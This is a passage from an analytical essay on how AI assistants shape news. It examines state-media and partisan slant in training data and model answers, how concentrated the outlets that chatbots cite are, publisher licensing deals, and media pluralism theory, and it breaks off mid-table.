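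The fourth and fifth studies are experiments that varied the language of the question, so they show that language changes the answer but not how much of the change comes from state media. Ordinary Chinese writers may also be more positive about China than English-speaking ones are, and the third study found that even random Chinese web pages made Llama 2 somewhat more favourable. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six together. That seems right about the direction of the effect, though the studies don't measure how much of a commercial model's slant comes from state text.

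### Newer models

The audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated several of the audits in 2026. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable answers in the local languages of countries with less press freedom.

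The methods changed somewhat between the two rounds. The new audits mostly used a panel of six models as judges, and left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions in the cross-national test, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, the measured slant may be too low or too high.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models completed more of the state phrases. The comparison with older models is less clean here because the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The new scoring method counted the phrase anywhere in the output, so a longer output had more chances to match.

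A test that measures only the difference between a model's answers in two languages cannot detect a slant that both share. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer won only 59% of its comparisons about China, but this small gap is not evidence of balance, because the model's English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy".

In such a model, the developer's choices or its government's rules probably matter in addition to the web text. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) found that on American governance and foreign policy, a model's country of origin predicted differences in bias better than the prompt's language did. Later training does not easily remove a slant. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove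 the Chinese state's framing.

Slant towards a government can also come with factual errors. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources that chatbots rely on in each language, which could include pages retrieved when the question is asked. Ten claims are too few for a precise estimate.

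### Left and right in English corpora

Text on the English-language web also has a political slant, although no government dictates what people write there. Ceron and colleagues took large random samples from six datasets used to train three open model families. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with non-political documents counted as neutral.

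| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference judgements | Post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

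Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere, by a factor of 1.66 to about 6.3. The left-leaning documents gave more space to minority rights, renewable energy and housing, and the right-leaning ones to taxation, Christianity and gun laws. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), a study of 15 political topics in C4, found a similar left lean on social questions such as abortion and gender equality, but a fairly even split on economic ones.

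Ceron and colleagues also measured the corpora's stances on eight broad policies. For each policy, they used a language model to count the documents in support (*S*) and in opposition (*O*), and calculated

corpus stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 sampled documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. On law and order, 705 were in favour and 919 against, a much weaker stance of −0.13.

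They compared these scores with the models' answers to the European voting statements. The average correlation between corpus and model stances was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was statistically significant for every model-dataset pair except Pythia and The Pile, where it was 0.66 and many of the model's answers were invalid.

### How much the correlation proves

Each correlation is based on only eight policies, so the estimates are imprecise. Falcon 2's correlation is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The eight policies are also not really independent, because someone who supports a larger welfare state often supports environmental protection too.

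The corpora's stances were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, and all four pretraining corpora were on the same side of every issue. A model trained on RefinedWeb would therefore probably match Dolma 3 nearly as well as its own corpus. To show that a model's opinions come from its particular training text, researchers would need corpora that disagree, and would have to check that each model matches its own corpus most closely.

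This similarity matters as much as the correlation, and it counts against a large effect of curation, because four corpora built by different teams with different filters ended up with much the same politics. The strength of the lean did vary somewhat with curation. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues consider the least curated, differed significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 on foreign policy and free markets, and had more left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. With four corpora, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it doesn't support the idea that ordinary quality filters push a corpus to the left.

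All four corpora are mostly English, and nobody chose their documents by reliability rating or commercial licence. The finding therefore provides little evidence about a corpus in which a few newspapers supply most of the news, and none about languages with much less text.

Errors in the labels could change the ratios considerably. The classifier found 81% of the left-leaning web documents in a test set and 89% of the right-leaning ones, so it probably missed more on the left. False alarms could matter more. The classifier wrongly labelled 14% of neutral news articles as political. Ordinary web pages, such as recipes, are surely easier to classify, but the web test set contained no neutral documents, so the error rate on them is unknown. If it were 2%, false alarms would make up nearly a third of the documents labelled political in Dolma 3, where about 94% of documents are neutral. If all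 those false alarms were labelled left-leaning, the true left-to-right ratio would be about 0.9 instead of 1.77.

That is an extreme case, but there is some reason to expect uneven errors. The classifier's instructions list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. But "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States, so the classifier might label a dry legal guide as left-leaning.

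Ceron and colleagues ran a second check, by news outlet, and again found more text from the left. Of the 94 popular American outlets on their list, 74 counted as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same amount of text, 79% of it would have come from left-leaning outlets. The actual shares were between 80% and 86%, so most of the imbalance was already in the list.

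*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) covered more issues, comparing eight models with five open corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases about subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The models' answers followed the stances in their training text and did not correlate strongly with public opinion in surveys. This supports the link that Ceron and colleagues found, though for most of the models the corpora only approximated the real training text.

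### What post-training adds

The two post-training datasets had the most lopsided ratios, although they contained less political content. The example answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and the preference judgements on three. Some of this may come from safety training. These datasets often cover stereotypes, inclusion and harmful requests, and a reply that declines to demean a minority can easily count as support for a liberal society.

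Olmo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training as it did afterwards, so post-training does not seem to create the stances from nothing. Before post-training, the model's stances had a correlation of 0.91 with the late pretraining text. After training on the example answers, they had a correlation of 0.96 with those answers. The clearest change was that the stances became stronger, but part of that increase may only mean that the model got better at answering questionnaires, since models that have had only pretraining often fail to follow instructions.

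The evidence here comes from a single model family, and not all of it agrees. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' political leanings and their post-training data. To find where a slant comes from, a developer would have to test the model after each stage of training, which outsiders can do for Olmo 3 but not for GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

### Could one publisher change a model's viewpoint?

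In an early direct test of the effect of partisan text, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of partisan news and social media posts. The models picked up political leanings, but most shifts were small. On the social axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, RoBERTa moved an average of 1.60 points after training on social media and 0.64 after training on news.

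These small shifts are compatible with the 80% win rate for Chinese scripted news, because a win rate measures how often answers shift, not how far. The materials also differed, since a government script repeats the same phrases in hundreds of newspapers, while even a partisan newspaper prints many stories by different writers.

News outlets differ in ways that a model could learn. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared how positive the text in C4 was when it mentioned Jewish and Arab people. The gap in favour of Jewish people was 7.5 percentage points across the whole corpus, 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and zero in Al Jazeera articles. Licensing one of these outlets instead of the other would supply text with a different slant.

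No published study appears to have shown that a particular commercial licence changed the stance or framing of a deployed model. The small amount of text involved gives some reason to doubt a broad effect. A newspaper archive of five million articles, at 800 tokens each, would make up about 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token training run. By comparison, Chinese state-coordinated text made up as much as 24% of the pages on some political terms. A licensed newspaper could come close to that share only in a small language or on subjects that few others cover, such as one town's water.

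A proper test of a training licence would need several models trained from scratch with the newspaper's archive and several trained without it. In the second group, the developer would replace the archive with the same amount of news from other publishers, matched by date and subject. Otherwise the test would measure the effect of adding news in general. The developer would also have to remove copies of the newspaper's articles from the web text of both groups, and give all the models the same post-training. The effect of the licence is then

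effect = average *V* with the archive − average *V* with the matched news

where *V* is a measure of viewpoint that the researchers fix in advance. For stance, it could be the score on a set of policies. For framing, it could be the share of answers about water pollution that name the company as the main cause. Readers with different politics should judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in the win rate from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons. They would also need several models in each group, because two training runs on the same text can differ by chance.

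Training that many large models would be very expensive. Testing a display licence would cost much less, because a developer could switch access to one newspaper on or off at random each time someone asks about the news, and compare the answers. The earlier experiment on territorial disputes did something similar with state media, but it used old models and questions from researchers.

Outsiders would have to rely on timing. *Le Figaro*'s deal with OpenAI offers one opportunity. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions about French politics before and after the newspaper's articles appear, and ask another assistant without the deal on the same days. The estimate would be

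effect = (ChatGPT after − ChatGPT before) − (other assistant after − other assistant before)

The subtraction removes the effect of changes in the news, which affect both assistants, but not the effect of any new model OpenAI releases in the same weeks. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the test with several publishers and dates.

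## Concentration: how few owners supply the answers

Concentration is the degree to which a few participants hold most of a market, whether of readers, revenue or links in AI answers. A newspaper that supplies half of an assistant's news matters far more to the assistant's users than one that supplies a hundredth. Licences and opt-outs can affect concentration because they help determine which publishers an assistant can draw on.

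### Counting owners

Suppose nine owners supply all the news in a country. The largest has 30% of the readers, the next three have 20%, 15% and 10%, and the other five have 5% each. The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the four largest owners, which is 75% here. It would also be 75% if one owner had 72% and the next three had 1% each, so it can miss a dominant owner.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) gives large owners more weight by squaring every percentage share before adding them up:

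HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

In the example, the HHI is 900 + 400 + 225 + 100 + (5 × 25) = 1,750. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of owners, which is how many equally sized owners would produce the same index. The country in the example has nine owners, but its effective number is 5.7.

If the second and third owners merge, their shares of 20% and 15% become one share of 35%. The HHI rises by 2 × 20 × 15 = 600, to 2,350, and the effective number of owners falls to 4.3. An index that treats each newspaper as a separate competitor does not change, because both papers still publish, even though one company now appoints both editors and sets both budgets.

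The American journalist Ben Bagdikian made the best-known count of this kind. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) summarises his finding that some fifty companies owned half of the American media in 1983, and six did by 2000. The economist Eli Noam later compared 30 countries, mostly using data on newspapers. He also proposed dividing the HHI by the square root of the number of owners, so that if two markets have the same HHI, the one with more owners scores lower. The example market has nine owners, so its Noam index is 1,750 / 3, or about 583.

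Carragher and Carley extended such comparisons to 77 countries. They looked up the owners of 9,761 news sites in Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and weighted each site by its estimated visits. Grouping sites by owner raised the typical country's HHI by 30%. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median HHI was 1,715, with 29% of visits going to the largest owner and 72% to the top four, so the invented country is fairly typical.

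They also found some evidence that ownership matters inside newsrooms. Across 55 countries, journalists reported more pressure from owners where the largest owner had a larger share of visits (a correlation of 0.36). Concentration measured by outlet rather than by owner had no significant correlation with this pressure (0.14).

The index does not account for who the owners are. Britain has 215 identified owners but an HHI of 1,877, of which the BBC's 40% share contributes 1,600 points. Turkey has only 26 identified owners and a lower HHI of 1,360, but Reporters Without Borders scores its press freedom at 29 out of 100. A market with a large public broadcaster that has an independent charter can therefore score worse on the index than one where several owners all fear the same government.

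### Citations compared with visits

Carragher and Carley then asked whether AI systems spread their citations as widely as readers spread their visits. Their main data came from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools and records which sites five AI systems cite. The questions came from the "People Also Ask" suggestions in Google's search results. For each country, they divided the HHI of citations by the HHI of visits to the same outlets. A ratio above 1 means citations are more concentrated than visits. The table gives the median across countries.

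| System | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries with a ratio above 1, by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 47 of 53 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 42 of 54 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 39 of 54 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 41 of 54 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 35 of 54 |

ChatGPT's ratio of 1.33 would raise the invented country's HHI from 1,750 to about 2,330, almost exactly as much as merging its second and third owners would. Grok's ratio would raise it to about 1,940.

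A second dataset, AI Search Arena, adds Perplexity and GPT-4o, bringing the number of systems to seven. It comes from a website where people ask two AI search systems the same question and choose the better answer. Citations were again more concentrated than visits, but the data were too sparse for precise estimates by owner.

The systems also resemble one another more than their common link to popularity would explain. Within a typical country, the ranking of outlets by one system's citations had a correlation of 0.51 with their ranking by visits, and the most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. If popularity were the only thing two systems had in common, their rankings would have a correlation of about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, but the actual correlation was 0.65. The additional similarity could come from similar search indexes, a shared preference for text in English,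 or many of the same publishers blocking the systems' crawlers.

Some of the excess concentration probably comes from how few articles an answer cites. If an assistant cites three articles and a search always ranks the same ten outlets in the same order, the bottom seven never appear, however good they are. The top few links on an ordinary results page would be a fairer comparison than visits, since earlier audits found that search engines also concentrate news links.

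Small samples also push the index up. If a system chose outlets exactly in proportion to their visits, and independently each time, the expected index after *N* citations would be

expected HHI = HHI + (10,000 − HHI) / *N*

With 20 citations, the invented country's index would be about 2,160 instead of 1,750, a ratio of 1.24 even without favouritism. With 1,000 citations, the difference almost disappears. This effect matters most for small countries and for the Arena data.

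The Ahrefs questions are proprietary and weighted towards English and the United States. English-language outlets make up 27% of the sites but receive 62% of the citations, compared with 40% of the visits. However, the typical ratio by owner was still 1.38 when Carragher and Carley looked only at those outlets. Missing ownership labels are a larger weakness, since only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites had one. In Britain, a check against an independent directory found 54% of corporate titles in the data but only 9% of independent ones. Citations and visits cover the same labelled sites, so these gaps should distort the ratio less than the level of either index. But the data still omit many of the small publishers that concentration would hurt.

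The ratio also tended to be higher in countries where ownership was less concentrated (a correlation of −0.32), which would mean that AI search increases concentration most in the most diverse markets. Part of that pattern could be an arithmetic effect, because the index for visits is the denominator of the ratio, and underestimating it makes a country look less concentrated and its ratio look larger.

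### A merger and a scenario

On 6 October 2026, Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery for more than $110 billion, putting CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher and Carley estimate that the merger raised the concentration index (HHI) of American online news by 9.9%. They compared this with a scenario in which all visits that now come from ordinary search come through Google's AI Overviews (the AI answers above its search results) instead, and outlets receive those visits in proportion to how often the Overviews cite them. That would raise the American index by 33.3%, about 3.4 times as much, and the median country's index by 26.3%.

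The scenario is not a forecast, because readers click only about one AI citation link in twenty. Most outlets are more likely to lose visits, and nobody has shown that the remaining visits follow the citations. A merger also lets one company close a newsroom or replace an editor at a former competitor, whereas the *Guardian* gains no power over the *Telegraph* by being cited more often. Still, the comparison shows that a change to one company's citation rules could move as much attention as a merger that regulators spend months reviewing.

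### State outlets in their own languages

The Ahrefs data showed no general preference for state-controlled media, but they rest on questions in English. About 40% of the Arena questions are in other languages. Carragher and Carley selected those that users asked in their own country's language and counted citations to that country's outlets. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the share of citations that their visits would predict, and commercial outlets with a similar share of visits received 0.61 times the predicted share. Relative to their visits, the systems therefore cited state outlets 1.65 times as often as comparable commercial ones. State outlets received 16.7% of the citations when the question was in the national language and 6.0% when it was in English.

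Russia and China account for most of this, with 391 of the 426 state-media citations in the ten countries that the paper lists separately. When each country counts equally, the typical ratio of citations to visits is 2.71, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 9.87, so the data cannot show a general pattern. Users also chose their own questions, and someone writing in Russian may be more likely to ask about a Kremlin announcement, for which a state outlet is an obvious source. Waight and colleagues avoided that problem by translating the same questions, and their results point the same way.

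Concentration can also occur when one foreign source displaces local ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from the BBC's same-day reporting in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details.

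### How far providers differ

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examines the Arena data in more detail, so its results overlap with part of Carragher and Carley's evidence. The data cover 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 and 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. News outlets received 9% of the roughly 366,000 citations.

OpenAI's models concentrated their news citations on fewer outlets than Google's or Perplexity's did. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the AP 12.2%. The 20 most-cited outlets together received 67.3%, compared with 31.9% for Google and 28.5% for Perplexity. The HHI calculated from Yang's published shares is about 800 for OpenAI, equivalent to roughly 12 equally cited outlets. For each of the other two companies, the equivalent is at least 80 outlets. These figures pool users from many countries and do not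 group outlets by owner, so they are not comparable with the national indexes.

Yang used a different measure, the Gini index, which runs from 0 when all outlets get the same number of citations to nearly 1 when one outlet gets them all. OpenAI was again the most unequal, at 0.83. But Perplexity scored higher than Google, 0.77 to 0.69, although its top 20 outlets had a smaller share of citations. Perplexity cited 1,430 different outlets and Google 881, and many of Perplexity's appeared only once or twice. Adding a rarely cited outlet raises the Gini index but barely changes the HHI. The HHI is the better guide to how few owners supply the answers, because a system should not be rated as more concentrated for also citing many small outlets.

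Models from the same company cited outlets in very similar proportions, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Models from different companies scored only 0.11 to 0.58. These low scores are compatible with the agreement that Carragher and Carley found, because two systems may rank hundreds of outlets in much the same order and still differ over the handful at the top, which supply most of the citations. A reader who consults two assistants will therefore usually see a wider range of sources than either provides alone.

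OpenAI's news citations were the most concentrated, and they also went to the best-rated sources. By the combined ratings of Lin and colleagues, 96.2% of OpenAI's rated news citations went to high-quality outlets, compared with 92.2% for Google and 89.7% for Perplexity. Outlets with mainly Republican audiences received at most 1.2% of any company's news citations, while those with mainly Democratic audiences received between 14.5% and 26.3%. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers that both cited news, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the sources had a significant effect on which answer people preferred. Customer choice is therefore unlikely to correct a narrow range of sources.

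News is only part of what these systems cite. The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* describes research on a wider range of topics, in which chatbots often cited less well-known sites than Google did. Even the system with the narrowest coverage included 71% of the topics found across all the search tools.

### What British users see

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, ran a smaller test in October and November 2025. It put 100 news questions generated by a Claude model to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and collected more than 2,500 links. AI Overviews appeared for only 61 questions. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited each outlet, while Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, gives each outlet's share of the links to news publishers.

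| Tool | Top outlet | Share of answers | Share of news links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *Guardian* | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | *Guardian* | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

On average, the top outlet had 34% of a tool's news links, about four times as many as the next outlet. That outlet alone would contribute 1,156 points to the HHI. ChatGPT cited the *Telegraph* in 4% of its answers, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1%, and the *Daily Mail* and the BBC in none. With only 100 questions, small differences mean little, and we cannot reliably rank the *Telegraph* above GB News, but the gap between the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph* is far too large to be due to chance.

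### Do licences buy citations?

The *Guardian* has a licence with OpenAI, and IPPR suggests that such deals help explain which outlets appear in AI answers. The licence may well help the *Guardian* in ChatGPT, but it cannot explain why the paper also came top in Gemini. The *Guardian*'s articles are free to read, unlike most of the *Telegraph*'s. The BBC was missing from both tools.

Yang's figures are stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* names 14 publishers as partners that gave feedback on the product. Seven of them (Reuters, the AP, the *Financial Times*, *Time*, *El País*, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*) received 50.7% of the OpenAI models' news citations. Of these seven, only the AP was in Google's top 20, with 2.0%, and only Reuters and the AP were in Perplexity's, with a combined 2.4%. All three companies' models answered questions from the same website in the same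 weeks, so the public's interests are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A deal could have this effect by giving OpenAI access to articles that other companies' crawlers cannot reach, or by leading OpenAI to rank its partners higher. When it launched the search feature, OpenAI said that it used third-party search providers and "content provided directly by our partners", according to The Star's *OpenAI adds new search function to ChatGPT* (2024), which fits the first explanation. There is some evidence for the second too. A press report quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer* cites an unnamed person familiar with that deal, who said Axel Springer's articles would get a "favorable position" in ChatGPT's results.

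The best test so far is *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, in which Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues put news questions from German-speaking countries to ChatGPT's website and to the API, which lets other software use the same company's models. The Decoder reports that they collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. Axel Springer's *Welt* and *Bild* received about 13% of the references on the website and 2% through the API. *Welt* was the most-cited source on the website and ranked 61st through the API.

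The website favoured well-known media in general, so the contract does not account for all of that difference. Public broadcasters' share was also higher there, at 34.6% compared with 12.2%, but this was less than a threefold increase, while Axel Springer's share rose more than sixfold. *The new gatekeepers*, by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs, describes a separate German count in which ChatGPT cited *Welt* more than the other nine of its top ten sources combined.

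Deals do not always lead to frequent citation, though. *Time* also had a deal with Perplexity but did not make its top 20, and Google's agreement with the AP for Gemini did not bring the agency a share close to the one it had at OpenAI. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that OpenAI's partners appear far more often in its answers than in its competitors', and that at least one partner is cited much more on ChatGPT's website than through the API. OpenAI would have to publish which articles its search found, as well as which it cited, to show whether partners appear more often because the search has access to their articles or because it prefers them.

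### The missing broadcaster

Blocking explains the BBC's absence much better than licences explain the *Guardian*'s success. The BBC blocks AI crawlers, and OpenAI told City AM that it respects "the choice of publishers like BBC News" to keep their content out of ChatGPT's answers.

Google runs two of the four tools, which allows a useful comparison. At the time of the test, Tobitt notes, a publisher could opt out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but could not opt out of AI Overviews without affecting it. The BBC had no links in Gemini but 41% of the news links in AI Overviews. Google's systems could evidently find BBC articles and ranked them highly, so poor quality or irrelevance cannot explain the BBC's absence from Gemini.

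Perplexity is the exception. The BBC blocked Perplexity's crawler and threatened to sue, yet remained its top news source. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers. Perplexity said it respected robots.txt and had told the operators of the outside crawlers it works with to do the same.

When a large outlet leaves, concentration can rise or fall. If the BBC had 40% of a tool's links and withdrew, and the others kept their relative shares, each would grow by two-thirds. An outlet with 12% would rise to 20%. The HHI would fall if the rest of the market were fragmented, even though users had lost the country's most popular news source.

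Without links to the BBC, models may still supply most of the facts it reports. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet hardly ever cited the BBC, but correctly answered 85.0% and 90.4% of the questions based on its stories. Other outlets had presumably reported the same events. Guessing and background knowledge also helped, since models with search switched off still got 51% to 61% right.

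### Why citations do not measure training

None of these figures shows which publishers shaped a model during training. In the IPPR test, for example, ChatGPT never linked to the BBC, but its models may still have learned from years of BBC reporting in Common Crawl's old snapshots.

Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with search switched off. On stories from before a model's training cutoff, 74% of the responses showed at least some knowledge, and 92% of those named no source. Accuracy dropped sharply for later stories, which is good evidence that the knowledge came from training. The drop does not show whether a model learned about a story from a newspaper, a news agency or Wikipedia.

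When the models named a source, they named some outlets far more often than others. The public broadcaster CBC received 238 of the 761 mentions, and the *Montreal Gazette* received one. But Grok produced 95% of those mentions, so they mostly reflect how one company's model responds. A model could have learned about a Montreal scandal from the *Gazette* and still have named the CBC, the outlet most often associated with Canadian news.

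The links an assistant shows are an incomplete record even of what it retrieved. With search on, Gemini covered an article's distinctive reporting in 81% of Bridgman and Owen's tests but credited the source in only 6%. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, likewise concludes that the final citations don't list everything a search returned. If a national newspaper rewrites the local report on contaminated tap water, an assistant may link to the national paper and so credit that paper's owner for the local reporter's work.

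Measuring concentration in training would start with the number of tokens from each owner. If *t*ᵢ is the number of tokens from owner *i* that survive filtering, and *r*ᵢ is how many times the developer repeats them, the owner's share of the news is

*s*ᵢ = 100 × *r*ᵢ*t*ᵢ / (*r*₁*t*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*t*ₙ)

and the HHI follows from these shares as before. Researchers can already do part of this for open corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted the tokens in FineWeb by the reliability of the outlet, and adding ownership labels would be a modest extension. They would also have to trace copies, because an AP story on 200 newspaper sites would otherwise count towards the newspapers' owners instead of the AP. For commercial models, only the developers have the necessary counts, and the summaries that EU law requires do not include them.

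Even a complete count would measure only exposure. Researchers could measure influence by repeating the matched-model test of a training licence for each of the largest owners, which is feasible with small open models. That would show whether the companies that dominate the links also dominate what the models have learned.

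## Pluralism: what media theory and law protect

A concentration index shows how few owners supply an assistant's news, but not why more would be better. Media scholars have proposed several reasons, and they disagree about whether to vary the owners, the content, or what people end up reading.

Much of the debate distinguishes external from internal pluralism. External pluralism is diversity among separately owned outlets, as when British newspapers back different parties. Internal pluralism is diversity of views within one outlet or service. British law requires some internal pluralism from broadcasters, whose news programmes must treat political controversies with due impartiality.

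### Spreading power among owners

C. Edwin Baker, an American legal scholar, made the best-known case for dispersed ownership in *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007). Democracy gives each citizen one vote, and Baker thought it should also spread the power to shape opinion as evenly as practical. Dispersal also guards against abuse. One of his examples was Silvio Berlusconi, whose control of Italy's main private television channels helped him become prime minister. An owner of that size is a risk even while behaving well, because the good behaviour may not last. Baker also thought large media companies were under more pressure to cut reporting for profit.

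On this view, the goal is to spread power over the media among many people, rather than to vary the content. It isn't a problem if twenty independent editors all blame the water company for the lead in the town's tap water. But an owner who tells twenty editors to print twenty different opinions still has all the power.

Economists have a good objection, which is that rival owners may offer less variety than a single one. Peter Steiner made the argument about American radio in 1952. Suppose 900 people want national politics and 200 want news of the town council, and outlets that cover the same subject split its audience equally. Two rivals will both cover national politics, because 450 readers each is better than 200. A single owner of both outlets gains nothing by splitting its own audience, so it puts one outlet on each subject and reaches 1,100 people. In general, *n* rivals all stay with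 the popular subject as long as

*M* / *n* > *m*

where *M* is the larger audience and *m* the smaller. Here it takes five rivals before one of them covers the council. The result depends on what readers will put up with. Jack Beebe showed in 1977 that if the minority would accept the popular subject as a second choice, a single owner may save money by offering nothing else.

Two studies offer evidence for Steiner's side. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel, in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), studied American radio after a 1996 law relaxed limits on local ownership. Consolidation reduced the number of stations but increased the number of formats relative to the number of stations, and they found some evidence that it also increased variety overall. Lisa George's *What's Fit to Print* (2007) used data on reporters' assignments from 1993 to 2004 and found that newspapers covered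 a wider variety of topics where ownership was more concentrated.

Both studies measured formats or topics rather than stances, and Baker's main concern still holds, because an owner who adds a jazz station still appoints every news editor in the group. An AI assistant is an extreme case of Steiner's single owner. It serves every audience, and it can answer a question about the council as easily as one about a national election, provided somebody has reported on the council. It will probably cover a wide range of subjects, but that does not spread control over the answers.

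### What people actually encounter

Philip Napoli's *Deconstructing the Diversity Principle* (1999) distinguishes three kinds of diversity that regulators had tended to conflate. Source diversity covers who owns the outlets and programmes and who works on them. Content diversity covers formats, the people portrayed and the viewpoints expressed. Exposure diversity covers what audiences actually see or read, and Napoli divides it into horizontal and vertical exposure. Horizontal exposure is how an audience spreads across the available content at one time, and vertical exposure is how varied one person's reading is over a longer period.

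American policy assumed that varied owners would produce varied content, and that people would then encounter it. Napoli pointed out that regulators had rarely checked either step. His concern rests on the theory of a marketplace of ideas, in which citizens judge better after meeting competing views, so a view that is printed but never read contributes little. However, a government can limit how many stations a company owns without monitoring what anyone reads or watches, but it can hardly improve exposure without doing so.

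The number of news sources people use doesn't show how many independent accounts they see. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that a fifth of UK adults now use tools such as ChatGPT for news. The same research found that adults see about 12 news sources a month on average, and 25-to-34-year-olds about 18, according to Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news*. Twelve sources could provide independent accounts of an event, or a single app could have shown the same agency story under 12 names.

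Kari Karppinen, a Finnish media scholar, takes this further in *Rethinking Media Pluralism* (2013), arguing that counting outlets makes a political question look technical. More outlets can mean more choice among similar things, while the same groups still decide what counts as news. Karppinen draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who sees conflict as a permanent part of democracy. On this view, there is no natural balance that an index could measure progress toward. He values pluralism because it keeps existing power open to challenge, especially from people it excludes. An assistant could improve its concentration index by citing ten more celebrity sites without making the residents with lead in their water any better heard.

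However, I think a regulator would struggle to apply a rule to challenge existing power. A court can check whether an owner has more than 30% of a market, but under this rule an official has to decide whose power to challenge, and a government that dislikes a newspaper can choose that newspaper.

Natali Helberger, a law scholar in Amsterdam, concentrates on exposure. *Exposure Diversity as a Policy Goal* (2012) argues that when content is abundant, it is not enough for the law to secure its supply, because people depend on whatever helps them find it. With Karppinen and Lucia D'Acunto, in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (2018), Helberger distinguished several aims for such software. It could help people pursue their own interests, show them opposing arguments so that they can deliberate, or give room to marginal and dissenting voices. These aims conflict.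 A recommender that gives someone only the football results they ask for meets the first aim but not the second.

The standard objection to exposure diversity is that it is paternalistic, because someone has to decide what mixture of viewpoints is healthy and then give it to adults who did not ask for it. This objection is weaker against an assistant that offers a wider range and lets people decline it.

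### Three services and one water story

All four accounts assume that readers can tell one outlet from another. That assumption fails when an assistant combines many articles into one answer, so having a variety of outlets no longer guarantees that people read varied coverage.

Suppose twenty publishers with equal readerships cover the contaminated water. Twelve blame the company for leaving old pipes in the ground, five blame the regulator for holding down prices, and three blame the council for ignoring complaints. The table shows the percentage of people who see each explanation if each person reads one newspaper, or if everyone uses one of three invented services.

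| | Company | Regulator | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper each | 60 | 25 | 15 |
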